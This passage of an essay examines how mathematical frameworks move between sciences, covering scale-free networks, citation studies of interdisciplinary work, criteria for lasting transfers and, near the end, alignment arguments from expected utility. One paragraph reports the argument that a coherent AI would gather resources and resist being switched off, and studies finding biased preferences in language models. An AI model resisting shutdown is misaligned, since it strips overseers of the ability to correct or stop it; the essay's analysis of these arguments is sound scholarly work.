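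Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed an explanation in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). Suppose a network grows one node at a time, and each new node links to m older nodes, chosen with probability proportional to the number of links they already have. This rule for choosing nodes is called preferential attachment. The result takes three steps to derive.

1. After t nodes have joined, the network has mt links and so 2mt link ends. A node with k links gains new ones at the rate m × k/(2mt), or k/(2t).
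2. A node that joined at time s therefore has about m√(t/s) links at time t.
3. It has more than k links if it joined before s = t(m/k)². That is true of a share (m/k)² of all nodes.

With m = 2, the average is again four links, but now about 1% of nodes have 20 or more. The share with exactly k links falls off as 1/k³. A distribution proportional to k^(−γ), for some fixed γ, is called a power law. A network with such a distribution is called scale-free because the curve has no typical size at which it changes shape.

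Over the next few years researchers reported power laws in the web, the internet, cells, film casts and much else, and many took these as signs of a common principle. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, uses preferential attachment as an example of why researchers must check a model's assumptions as well as the curve it produces. The model assumes that nodes gain new links in proportion to the links they already have. Derek de Solla Price had already applied the idea to scientific citations in 1976, and in 2005 Sidney Redner tested the assumption on over a million citations in *Physical Review* and found that it held for papers with up to a hundred citations. For the web, Humphreys finds no conclusive evidence that the model describes how the links arose, and in many other applications researchers did not try to check the assumption.

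Two networks can have the same number of links at each node and still respond in opposite ways to an attack on their most connected nodes, depending on how the networks formed. Random failures should rarely harm a scale-free network that grew by preferential attachment, but an attacker who removes the hubs should break it apart. Researchers reported that the internet had this weakness. In 2005 John Doyle and colleagues pointed out that a router can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones, so engineers put the routers with the most connections near the edge, where they serve local customers. Removing one of these cuts off its customers but leaves the core intact.

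In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested for power laws in 928 networks from biology, technology, transport, social life and the study of information. They fitted a power law to the well-connected nodes of each network, checked whether random samples from that law would differ from it as much as the data did, and compared it with other curves. Only 4% of the networks met the strictest standard, and about half failed even the loosest. For most networks, a log-normal curve (one in which the logarithm of a node's number of links follows a bell curve) fitted as well or better. Both curves can look like straight lines on the usual plots with logarithmic axes.

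Barabási answered that the exact power law belongs to the simplest model, and that real networks also age, lose links and run into limits, all of which bend the curve. The strictest standard also required γ to lie between 2 and 3, while the original model gives exactly 3. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues, in *Scale-free networks well done* (2019), used a definition that requires a power law only as k becomes very large, and found that scale-free networks are not rare. These replies have some force, since physicists don't reject a law because friction disturbs it. But real networks are finite, so the looser the definition, the fewer observations could contradict it, and people in 1999 were interested in the stronger claim.

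Some useful results don't depend on who is right. In a standard model, a disease spreads if the ratio of its transmission rate to its recovery rate exceeds a threshold, which is the average number of contacts per person divided by the average of the squared number. If everyone has four contacts, the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. If 99% of people have three contacts and 1% have 103, the average is still four, but the threshold falls to about 0.035. Hubs reduce it whether or not the distribution of contacts follows a power law, and epidemiologists can calculate the threshold directly from the data.

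The mathematics of preferential attachment is sound and the mapping was clear, but the inference from the curve back to the process failed because few researchers checked the model's assumptions about how networks form. The model has lasted best in the study of citations, where Redner checked those assumptions.

### Market crashes

Models of market crashes borrowed from physics are still disputed. In the Johansen–Ledoit–Sornette model, traders imitate their neighbours much as spins in a magnet align, and near a critical moment a small disturbance can spread through the whole market. As the risk of a crash rises, prices must climb faster to compensate traders who stay in, and they oscillate faster as the critical moment approaches. Herfeld reports that Jhun and colleagues (2018) found limits to the analogy between crashes and phase transitions but still judged the model useful for explaining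 crashes. The strength of imitation is hard to measure, and the formula has seven adjustable numbers, enough to fit many past bubbles. The model also allows a bubble to end without a crash, so a single failed forecast cannot refute it. In 2009 Didier Sornette's group began sealing its forecasts and opening them months later, which at least prevents anyone from adjusting them afterwards.

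## What publication counts show about borrowed ideas

The case histories so far concern ideas famous enough to attract historians or critics. Publication databases also contain forgotten papers, so they give a better idea of how often work that crosses fields succeeds. Researchers using these databases nearly always measure success by citations, the references that later papers make to an earlier one. They call a paper a hit if it is among the most cited 5% or 10%.

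### Measuring the distance between fields

No database records where an idea came from, so researchers infer it from what a paper cites. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, went through the reference lists of 17.9 million papers from all fields and counted how often each pair of journals appeared in the same list. Two popular journals will often appear together by chance. To allow for this, Uzzi and colleagues swapped references between papers at random, without changing how many references each paper made or how many citations it received, and counted again. The score for a pair of journals is

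z = (actual count − average count after swapping) / (standard deviation of the counts after swapping)

If an ecology journal and an economics journal appear together in 25 lists, but in an average of 40 in the swapped versions, with a standard deviation of 5, then z is −3 and the pair appears less often than expected by chance. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

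Pairs from different disciplines are not always rare. In the 1990s only 40.1% of them scored below zero, presumably because many disciplines have long drawn on each other.

A different measure compares researchers with their own past. In 2025 Ryan Hill and colleagues used it to study what they call pivots, moves away from one's earlier research. Here is a small example with three journals:

| | Physics journal | Statistics journal | Biology journal |
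|---|---|---|---|
| References in earlier papers | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| References in the new paper | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Multiplying the two numbers in each column and adding the results gives 16. The length of each row, the square root of its summed squares, is 5, so the similarity is 16/(5 × 5), or 0.64. The size of the pivot is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The pivot size would be 0 if the new paper cited the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if the two rows had no journal in common.

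Researchers can also measure the distance between two subjects using language or behaviour. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, measured it from the wording of about ten million abstracts. As a check, they looked at how often students trained in one subject apply for a doctorate in the other.

None of these measures is based on equations. When Amit and colleagues calculated how many memories a Hopfield network can hold, they published in a physics journal and built on earlier work about spin glasses. A measure based on their references would probably show almost no movement out of physics.

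### Unusual combinations

Uzzi and colleagues summarized each paper by the median score of its journal pairs and by the 10th-percentile score, which only the rarest tenth of its pairs fall below. They then checked which papers from 1990 to 2000 were among the 5% most cited within eight years.

| Typical pair | Rarest tenth of pairs | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than in most papers | Rarer than chance | 9.11 |
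| More conventional than in most papers | Not rarer than chance | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Rarer than chance | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | Not rarer than chance | 2.05 |

Papers that combined mostly conventional work with a few unusual references had the highest hit rate. The rate peaked for papers whose typical pair of references was more conventional than that of 85% to 95% of all papers. Even with this mixture, nine in ten papers were not hits. These papers made up only 6.7% of the total, so they accounted for only about one hit in eight.

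In *The geography of novel and atypical research*, Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) repeated the analysis on a different database of almost 38 million papers. The same group had the highest hit rate, at 7.85 per 100 papers from the 1990s. Its advantage has shrunk, with the rate falling from 9.08 per 100 in the 1960s to 7.37 in the 2000s.

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) reports larger effects and covers 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. Shi and Evans trained a model on earlier years to predict which combinations would come next, rather than comparing papers with random shuffles. The model gave high odds to combinations of items that were both popular and close to one another in past use. A paper is surprising if its combination had low odds. They ran the model separately on a paper's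 keywords, which represent its contents, and on the journals it cites, which represent its context.

In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising contents were twice as likely as random ones to be hits, meaning in the top 10% of their year. Those with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely, and those with both were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits. One of the most cited papers, on a computer system for searching protein and DNA databases, was in the 97th percentile for context but only the 15th for contents, since it contained no surprising biological discovery. It gave biologists a tool that drew on computing, so it is closer to the transfers in the case histories than most papers in these databases are.

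Shi and Evans also measured "expeditions", in which researchers publish in a journal far from their background. The most surprising expeditions in biomedicine were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits, a stronger effect than for authors with varied careers or teams with mixed backgrounds. The pattern was similar in physics, but expeditions made no significant difference in patents.

Changing audience can also affect citations simply because some fields cite more than others. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (Larivière, Haustein and Börner, 2015) describes earlier work on Dutch physics in which interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than core ones. The gap narrowed when the researchers used relative measures of impact. Shi and Evans compared biomedical papers with all others from the same year, so some of the advantage of expeditions may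 come from the journals they reach.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues applied the pivot measure to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% reached the top 5% of citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. This gap appeared in nearly every field and has grown over five decades. It also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers into new areas, so the tendency of people to move when their work is going badly doesn't fully explain it.

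One reviewer questions parts of this study in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (The Unjournal, 2025). Among other objections, the reviewer argues that the study gives too little attention to the benefits of pivoting, that rewards may arrive too late for it to count them, and that journals are not the same as fields.

Established researchers give up expertise, contacts and a reputation when they change fields, which could explain the penalty. Students have much less to lose, so Xiang and colleagues examined 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large US university between 2013 and 2023, 38.5% of them in a different subject from the applicant's last degree. With grades, test scores and other characteristics held constant, a pivot of average size lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, from a base of 15.0%. The other two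 measures of distance gave reductions of 0.87 and 1.09 points. Students who pivoted and got in also took longer to finish. Their rate of graduating at any given time was 10.7% lower than that of students who stayed in their subject. The two groups published about as much and were cited about as often.

The penalty for students is much smaller than the one Hill and colleagues found, though the two outcomes are hard to compare. The students' penalty suggests that such penalties come partly from not knowing the new field, not only from leaving the old one.

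### Why both results can hold

Shi and Evans found that outsiders do unusually well, and Hill and colleagues found that people who move far do badly. At most, part of the explanation is that novel work does worse on average but produces more big successes. There is evidence of this for patents. Ke and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Lee Fleming in which new combinations of technologies received fewer citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. However, Hill and colleagues found the penalty in the share of hits as well as in the average, and Xiang and colleagues found no reliable sign of extra top performers among the students who had pivoted.

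The most successful papers in Uzzi and colleagues' study were conventional in most respects. Hill and colleagues report that large pivots connect only weakly with established combinations of earlier work, so many of them would fall in the lower half of the table above. Even papers there with some unusual pairs have a hit rate of 5.33%, barely above average. Outsiders can easily add unusual combinations, but their work often lacks the conventional base that the most successful papers had.

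Shi and Evans measured expeditions by the distance from the authors' past work to the journal that published the new paper, while Hill and colleagues measured pivots by how far the authors' references had changed. A physicist who publishes in a biology journal but still cites mostly physics has made a long expedition and a small pivot. Someone who takes a familiar formal framework to a new audience may do much the same. This is a guess, and testing it would require applying both measures to the same papers.

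Failed projects complicate the comparison further, because Shi and Evans could study only papers that had passed peer review. Suppose that 80 of every 100 ordinary projects lead to a paper and 10% of those papers are hits, for a total of 8 hits. If only 20 of every 100 expeditions lead to a paper and 35% of those papers are hits, the total is 7. Published expeditions would be 3.5 times as likely to be hits, yet someone choosing a project would have a slightly better chance of a hit with an ordinary one. These publication rates are invented, since nobody keeps a register of abandoned projects, but Hill and colleagues did find that larger pivots are less likely to be published.

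### Counting frameworks instead of papers

The studies so far count every kind of unusual combination, and few of those involve mathematics. Counting new methods does not isolate mathematical borrowing either. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, classified over 3 million papers and found that the share whose main contribution is a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. The methods they counted include laboratory techniques, instruments and software as well as equations, whether borrowed or developed within the field.

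Doehne and Herfeld, in *The Diffusion of Scientific Innovations*, followed a single formal framework, game theory. They collected 4,905 publications, nearly all from the last few decades, that cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on the subject. They then linked pairs of works from 1944 to 1970 that appeared no more than five years apart and that at least three of these publications cite together. This left 442 works with 971 links between them. Most social scientists at first found the book's mathematics too hard. Game theory spread through what Doehne and Herfeld call translators, works that adapted the ideas to the problems of a particular field, as Maynard Smith's papers did for biology.

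This is one framework, chosen because it succeeded, so it can't show how many others failed. Citation counts can also mislead. The network includes a 1961 paper by Daniel Ellsberg that rejects von Neumann and Morgenstern's account of utility for situations where nobody can assign meaningful probabilities, but a simple count would treat its citation as a sign of success. Such a count would also miss the many papers of the 1950s that mention "von Neumann–Morgenstern utility" without citing the book.

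Even approving citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether it is true, and catastrophe theory received many. Fredrickson and Losada's paper on positive emotions probably had the mix of references that does best in these studies, mostly ordinary psychology with a few very unusual sources. Its reference list would not have revealed that the mapping was baseless. Prize committees judge differently from citing authors. Shi and Evans found that Nobel-winning papers in medicine combine surprising contents with less surprising contexts than average, but this may only show that committees prefer work from their own field.

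Comparing the formulas themselves is a more direct approach. Noichl (2025), who argues that case studies are too narrow to support claims about science as a whole, compared the mathematics of 383,961 articles with their text to find structures that different disciplines share. But shared mathematics does not prove borrowing. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) surveys fields that use the mathematics of phase transitions and finds that between six and twelve developed it independently, depending on how strictly one defines independence. Power grid researchers developed it by analysing how failures spread, while urban growth researchers took it from biology.

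### What to expect of a new import

Going by these figures, a paper that introduces a borrowed framework has perhaps an 8 or 9 in 100 chance of becoming a hit if most of it builds on what the receiving field already does. The chance may be nearer 2 in 100 if its authors have moved far from their own earlier work. Both rates are for papers in general, and papers that borrow mathematical frameworks could do better or worse. The chance of a lasting result is probably lower still, since many hits fade, but nobody has measured it.

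New results seem to matter as well. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) compares papers by whether their theory, method or results are new. Compared with papers where all three were new, papers with a new theory and method but no new results received about 17% fewer citations over five years, while papers with a new method and results but no new theory received about 42% more. A newly borrowed framework often provides only a new theory and method.

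This is relevant to the UK AI Security Institute's plan to bring outside experts into AI safety, since some of them would have to make a large pivot. Working with people who already know the field might reduce the penalty. In the doctoral applications, the penalty was 74% smaller for applicants with a recommender who published in the new subject, but the difference was statistically significant under only two of the three measures of distance.

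Any such effort will also take time to judge. *Finding knowledge paths among scientific disciplines* (2013) describes a study of research on kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, in which topics took between 4 and 15.5 years to spread from one discipline to another. They spread mostly between disciplines that already cited each other. Ke and colleagues add that highly novel papers are less likely than others to be widely cited in their first years but more likely in the long run. A framework that alignment researchers took up two or three years ago could have few citations now and still prove important.

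## What separated the transfers that lasted

Publication counts suggest that most work applied far from its original field has little effect, but they cannot show why. Philosophers of science have proposed several explanations for why some transfers succeed. Each implies that certain transfers should last, so the explanations can be tested against the case histories.

### What the philosophers' accounts predict

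Mary Hesse, who distinguished material analogies from formal ones, also sorted the features of two systems into three kinds, which Knuuttila and Loettgers describe in *Magnetized Memories*. A positive analogy is a feature the systems share, a negative analogy is a known difference, and a neutral analogy is a feature nobody has compared yet, which gives researchers something to investigate. The philosopher Paul Bartha adds that an analogy supports a conclusion only if no known difference affects the relationship the conclusion depends on. On this view, a transfer should last if the two systems are alike in the respects that matter to the conclusion.

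It is hard to know beforehand which similarities between two systems matter for a transfer. The mathematics of magnets did better as a model of memory than catastrophe theory did as a model of aggression in dogs, even though dogs do switch suddenly between attack and flight, as catastrophe theory requires, and a magnet looks nothing like a memory.

Humphreys wants scientists to check explicitly that a framework's construction assumptions hold in their own field, rather than rely on judgements of resemblance. On this account, mathematics has no empirical content of its own. The same network can represent articles joined by citations or people joined by social contacts, so everything it implies about the world must come from the mapping between the network and what it represents. Scientists therefore need to know nothing about the field the framework came from. If Humphreys is right, transfers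 whose assumptions hold in the new field should last, whoever carries them out.

Knuuttila and Loettgers object that Hopfield could hardly have made such a check, because temperature and phase transitions don't correspond to anything measurable in real neural networks. They argue that a general idea travels with the equations, in this case cooperative behaviour, in which many simple units influence one another and produce a pattern none could produce alone. Hopfield pictured recall as water running into one of many valleys, and the spin glass supplied a landscape of that kind.

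An attractive general idea better explains why scientists adopt a framework than why the framework lasts. Catastrophe theory also had such an idea, that gradual causes can have sudden effects, and so did the theory of scale-free networks.

Justin Price looks at the receiving field instead. Herfeld describes Price's notion of a "landing zone", a system in that field that scientists can describe in terms that suit the mathematics. In Price's example from chemistry, researchers could apply certain physics models to molecules by treating each atom as a region of the molecule with definite boundaries. Preparing a field in this way can produce new concepts, but scientists may see it as a threat to the ones they already use. Price's account implies that a framework will fail where nobody can describe the subject in suitable terms, or where specialists refuse to.

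Bradley and Thébault (2019), in *Models on the Move*, separate two kinds of transfer that scientists often confuse. In "imperialism", researchers extend a model to new cases without changing what it represents. Economists do this when they explain the growth of cities by firms that weigh transport costs against wages. In "migration", the symbols come to stand for something entirely different. Some physicists, for example, have turned a model of colliding gas molecules into a model of wealth. Two people meet, pool their money and divide it at random. After many such meetings, the share of people with an amount m approaches the curve

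P(m) = e^(−m/T) / T

where T, the temperature in the original model, is now the average amount of money per person. The curve implies that 63% of people have less than the average, and its shape matches the bottom 80% to 90% of real wealth distributions.

The model assumes that only two parties interact at a time. Physicists can justify this for gases at ordinary densities, where three molecules rarely collide at once, but that reason doesn't apply to trade. Someone would have to show, for instance, that deals among many people can be broken down into deals between pairs. Bradley and Thébault expect migrated models to be unreliable until someone supplies new justifications of this kind.

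So far they agree with Humphreys, but they think the work requires people who understand both fields. Economists who attacked the wealth model overlooked the assumption about pairs, probably because mainstream economists often make it too. In a better example, one team adapted a method for tracing virus outbreaks to find where the Indo-European languages began. Languages borrow words, which can make them look more closely related than they are. The team, which included historical linguists, removed known borrowings and ran simulations to show that a moderate number of remaining borrowings would not upset the results. When the team tested the method on the Romance languages, it correctly placed their origin in Rome.

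Sometimes researchers also need a result from another field. Lin's *Knowledge Transfer, Templates, and the Spillovers* contrasts two uses of the same mathematics. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky borrowed from logic the idea of deriving strings of symbols by fixed rules, and used it to sort grammars into four classes. He needed no theorem about valid reasoning to do this. Computer scientists then worked out what memory a machine needs to recognise the strings that some of these grammars produce. A machine checking a string such as ABABAB only has to store the last letter. To check that a run of As is followed by an equally long run of Bs, the machine has to count the As, and no fixed amount of memory is enough for runs of every length.

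In 2004 Tecumseh Fitch and Marc Hauser reported that people could recognise patterns from both kinds of grammar, while tamarin monkeys could recognise only those from the simpler kind. They concluded that the monkeys lack a computational resource that people have. This conclusion depends on the computer scientists' result about memory as well as the experiment. Lin therefore considers Humphreys' position too strict, though not false.

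All these accounts are based mostly on successful transfers, and Herfeld finds that philosophers have not yet systematically discussed how a transfer leads to progress or prevents it.

### Five criteria and ten cases

The philosophers' accounts and the case histories suggest five candidate criteria:

- Researchers can measure the quantities that the symbols stand for.
- The construction assumptions hold in the receiving field, or researchers replace them with others that do.
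- Researchers reinterpret the framework in the receiving field's own terms.
- The framework has consequences that could have proved false.
- The people involved know both fields.

The table applies them to ten transfers, including several that failed. As far as possible, the grades are based on what researchers knew or had checked while the work was new.

| Transfer | Measurable | Assumptions | Reinterpreted | Could have proved false | Knew both fields | Result |
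|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson's law for mutations | Yes | Checked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Information theory in biology since the 1990s | Yes | Checked | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Evolutionarily stable strategies | With effort | Replaced | Yes | Yes | Partly | Lasted |
| Hopfield's memory network | In simulations | One false, but tested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Bit counts of the 1950s | No | Unchecked | No | Rarely | Some | Faded |
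| Comma-free code | Not until 1961 | Unchecked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuted |
| Lewontin's games against nature | Hardly | Doubtful | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Faded |
| Catastrophe theory of behaviour | No | Unchecked | In name only | Rarely | Some | Faded |
| The 2.9013 ratio | Partly | Unchecked | In name only | In principle | Not evident | Withdrawn |
| Scale-free networks | Yes | Rarely checked | Little needed | Yes | Some | Disputed |

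Some of these grades are debatable, but a few patterns don't depend on the close calls.

All four transfers that lasted had quantities that could be measured and made predictions that could have proved false. These criteria overlap, since only an observation can show that a prediction is false. Both look necessary, but neither is sufficient. The links in a network are easy to count, but that was not enough to make the network transfer last. The comma-free code made one of the sharpest predictions, and a single experiment refuted it.

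The bit counts of the 1950s show that correct mathematics does not guarantee a lasting transfer. Shannon's formula was as sound in 1952 as it was in the 1990s, and Thom's theorem and Lorenz's equations were sound too.

The criterion about assumptions separates the cases most cleanly, but Humphreys' version is too strict. Hopfield's model fails it because the model assumes symmetric synapses, and real synapses are not symmetric. But Hopfield's own simulation showed that the model still works with one-way connections, and Hamilton's gave a similar result for the genetics that the sex-ratio formula leaves out. A false assumption is acceptable if somebody shows that the conclusion holds without it. Researchers have to test this each time because the conclusion sometimes fails, as it did when network engineers treated data packets like phone calls.

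Judging in hindsight whether a framework's assumptions were sound risks circularity, because finding that they were is almost the same as finding that the framework worked. Asking whether anyone had tested them at the time is more informative. In each of the four lasting cases, someone had tested at least the most doubtful assumptions. In the other six, researchers had done so rarely or not at all.

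Reinterpretation seems helpful but not necessary. Biologists had to replace reasoning players with inherited strategies, but Erlang could apply Poisson's law to telephone calls almost unchanged. Reinterpretation also isn't enough on its own. Lewontin gave every term of game theory a biological meaning but chose the wrong player, and Losada renamed the variables of a heated fluid without justifying their new use. Reinterpretation seems to matter mainly when it replaces assumptions that obviously fail in the receiving field.

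Knowing both fields has the weakest record of the five factors. Lewontin knew game theory better than Maynard Smith did and got much less from it. Francis Crick had trained as a physicist and was among the leading biologists of his time, but the comma-free code he helped invent was wrong. Knowing both fields can still be indispensable for a particular step, as in Lin's example, or when physicists used the replica method to calculate how much a Hopfield network can store.

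Even a transfer that meets all five criteria may not matter much to the receiving field. Gardner's formula for the capacity of a neuron gives exact answers that anyone can test on a computer, but it concerns random patterns, which engineers seldom need to store. The measurements on the fly's neurons, in contrast, were relevant to a long-standing dispute among biologists. A field can also lose interest. Herfeld describes work with Marcel Boumans on an influential model in econometrics, the statistical study of economies. The model reflected a particular picture of the business cycle. When that picture changed, the model no longer seemed to represent the cycle well enough, and the progress it had brought was disrupted.

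### A check on predators and prey

None of the ten cases involves the Lotka–Volterra equations, so these offer a small independent test. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators:

dx/dt = (a − by)x
dy/dt = (−c + dx)y

Humphreys lists the assumptions behind the predator-prey equations. Without predators, the prey increase in proportion to their number, and without prey, the predators decline in proportion to theirs. Each species also changes the other's growth rate in proportion to its own numbers.

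The mathematician Vito Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish became more common in the upper Adriatic towards the end of the First World War, when there was less fishing. In his model, the prey's per-capita growth rate is a minus b times the number of predators, and the predators' is d times the number of prey minus c. Both populations cycle. For the prey to return to their starting number, their growth rate must average zero over a cycle, so the average number of predators must be a/b. By the same argument, the average number of prey is c/d. Fishing that removes both species at a rate h changes these averages to (a − h)/b and (c + h)/d, so less fishing should mean more predators and fewer prey.

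In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin used equations of the predator-prey form to explain booms and slumps. The employment rate replaces the prey, and labour's share of national income replaces the predators. When employment is high, workers can win higher wages, so their share of income rises. Profits and investment then fall, and so does employment. Wages grow more slowly until profits recover.

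Goodwin derived this from economic assumptions. Suppose that owners invest all their profits, that the country's capital is worth σ years of output, and that productivity and the labour force grow at rates α and β. Output then grows at the rate (1 − y)/σ, and the employment rate x follows

dx/dt = [(1 − y)/σ − α − β]x

This has the same form as the equation for the prey, with a = 1/σ − α − β and b = 1/σ. Labour's average share should therefore be a/b, or 1 − σ(α + β). With capital worth three years of output, productivity growth of 2% and labour-force growth of 1%, the predicted share is 91%. The actual share in rich countries is closer to 60%. An obvious possible cause of the gap is the assumption that owners invest all their profits. If they invest only a quarter, the predicted share becomes 64%.

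Goodwin's model does well on the criteria. Governments publish figures for both variables, the assumptions come from economics, and the model can give a wrong number that economists can trace to the assumption at fault. It should therefore have lasted, and economists still use it to study cycles. But Humphreys denies that it was a true transfer, because Goodwin built the equations from within economics and mainly borrowed methods for solving them. If so, the version that best meets the criteria also borrowed the least.

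Researchers who study how new products replace old ones often stayed closer to biology. In 1971 J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry described the market share of a new technology with an S-shaped curve. Others later hoped to explain such curves with a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations for competing species. *Transfer and templates in scientific modeling* describes two approaches. Some researchers translated the biology term by term, treating technologies as yeast cultures and a saturated market as the limit of what their surroundings could support. Christopher Farrell fitted the equations to the replacement of fountain pens by ballpoints and of soldered cans by lead-free ones. Saviotti and Mani instead began with an economic model that included obsolescence and learning by doing, and only then brought in the equations.

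A good fit to the S-shaped curve provides little support for the competition equations. If sales of the new and old products grow at rates g₁ and g₂, the new product's share s changes at the rate

ds/dt = (g₁ − g₂)s(1 − s)

This is an identity, and it produces an S-shaped curve whenever the difference between the two growth rates is constant. The competition equations give a constant difference if every sale slows the growth of both products equally. But two products that don't compete and grow at different steady rates produce the same curve.

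Farrell warned against reading the interaction terms as measures of technical performance, because no specific mechanism underlies the equations. In 2003 Morris and Pratt showed that the equations can reproduce Fisher and Pry's curve but only approximate the other curves forecasters use.

The term-by-term version does badly on the criteria because researchers can count sales but can estimate the strength of competition only by fitting the curve, and they seldom test the assumptions separately. We would therefore expect it not to produce a lasting explanation. Researchers still publish models of this kind, so the transfer looks successful if judged by the number of papers, but it is hard to name anything forecasters learned from them that they could not already learn from the simpler curves. This outcome is consistent with the criteria, though too unclear to be a strong test of them.

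### Hindsight and the choice of cases

With only four lasting transfers in the table, some patterns could be accidents. A criterion that is unrelated to success but present in half of all transfers would appear in all four lasting cases one time in 16. With five independent criteria of this kind, the chance that at least one looks necessary is 1 − (15/16)⁵, or 28%. Testing more criteria and reporting only the best would raise that chance further.

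The cases also include only transfers that historians celebrated or critics attacked. The thousands that nobody wrote about may have failed for more ordinary reasons, such as lack of money or a better method already in use. The strongest evidence comes from the two fields that tried the same framework twice. Quastler's symposium and the later work on neurons applied roughly the same mathematics to roughly the same science, as did Lewontin and Maynard Smith, so neither the mathematics nor the science can explain why the results differed.

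Hindsight bias is harder to remove, because the criteria come partly from cases whose outcomes were already known. Anyone applying Humphreys' rule strictly in 1982 would have rejected Hopfield's network for its symmetric connections, and information theory in biology would have looked like a clear failure in 1970. The safest remedy is to record forecasts before anyone knows the results, as Sornette's group did for market crashes. Nobody seems to have done this for transfers between sciences.

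## Alignment imports that rest mainly on theorems

Alignment theory is too young to have lasting results, so the five criteria can only forecast which of its imports will produce them. Four imports from economics and computer science rest mainly on theorems. Few people dispute the mathematics, so the main doubt is whether trained AI models meet the theorems' conditions.

### Expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory also covers choice under uncertainty. An agent chooses between lotteries, each of which gives every outcome x some probability p(x). The agent maximises expected utility if each outcome has a number u(x) such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average:

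U = Σ p(x) u(x)

Their theorem states that such numbers exist if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, which *There are no coherence theorems* lists:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
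- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The utilities come from the agent's choices. By convention, the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 0.7.

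Alignment researchers use this theorem to predict how advanced AI will behave. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to an option it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can sell it C, then B, then A again, leaving it with what it had but three pennies poorer. Capable agents should avoid such "money pumps", so they should act as if they maximise expected utility. Bales sets out this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. Many authors add that such an agent would probably pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

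*There are no coherence theorems* objects that the argument fails for completeness, the axiom that forbids gaps in an agent's preferences. A gap differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option may not settle the choice. An extra dollar settles the choice if you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, but it may not if you cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and your lost wedding album. An agent with such a gap might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for a slightly damaged egg. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it knows in advance which trades are coming and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy never makes it act against a preference. An agent can therefore avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. The objection also affects the other axioms, because the philosopher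 Johan Gustafsson's arguments for them in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) assume completeness.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any rule for choosing actions, we can define utility as 1 whenever the agent follows the rule and 0 otherwise. Even a robot that only twitches then maximises utility perfectly. Without a limit on what utility can depend on, "this system maximises utility" is true of every system and so predicts nothing.

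AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that coherence can still push agents towards having goals. Others argue that reinforcement learning that scores final results will penalise a model that trades in circles, even if someone could invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how developers train models and depends little on the theorem.

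*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the axioms on 23 language models by having them choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining property rights. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes produced cyclic preferences. As models grew, the utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

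Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by their average return and their risk. A language model gives each possible next word or symbol i a score uᵢ, and picks it with probability

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(uⱼ/τ)

where the "temperature" τ sets how random the choice is. Economists use the same formula for a consumer whose utility is uᵢ plus random noise. The match is exact, but it too is an identity. The real test is whether the scores stay put when the question changes in ways that should not matter.

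The twelve models only partly met the requirements of expected utility. All of them respected clear improvements in return and risk, and eleven scored above 0.95 out of 1 for transitivity. But adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two to the other, and scores on this test ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. Although the ranking mostly stayed the same, expected utility also requires stable strengths of preference.

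*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when models estimate what a person would pay. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent between keeping the first and swapping it for the second plus $10. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, but an AI that shops for a person would depend on such judgements.

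*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that the system has a stable utility function. That seems right for these results, because the models are often consistent in simple choices but their inconsistencies are too large to ignore.

### The off-switch game

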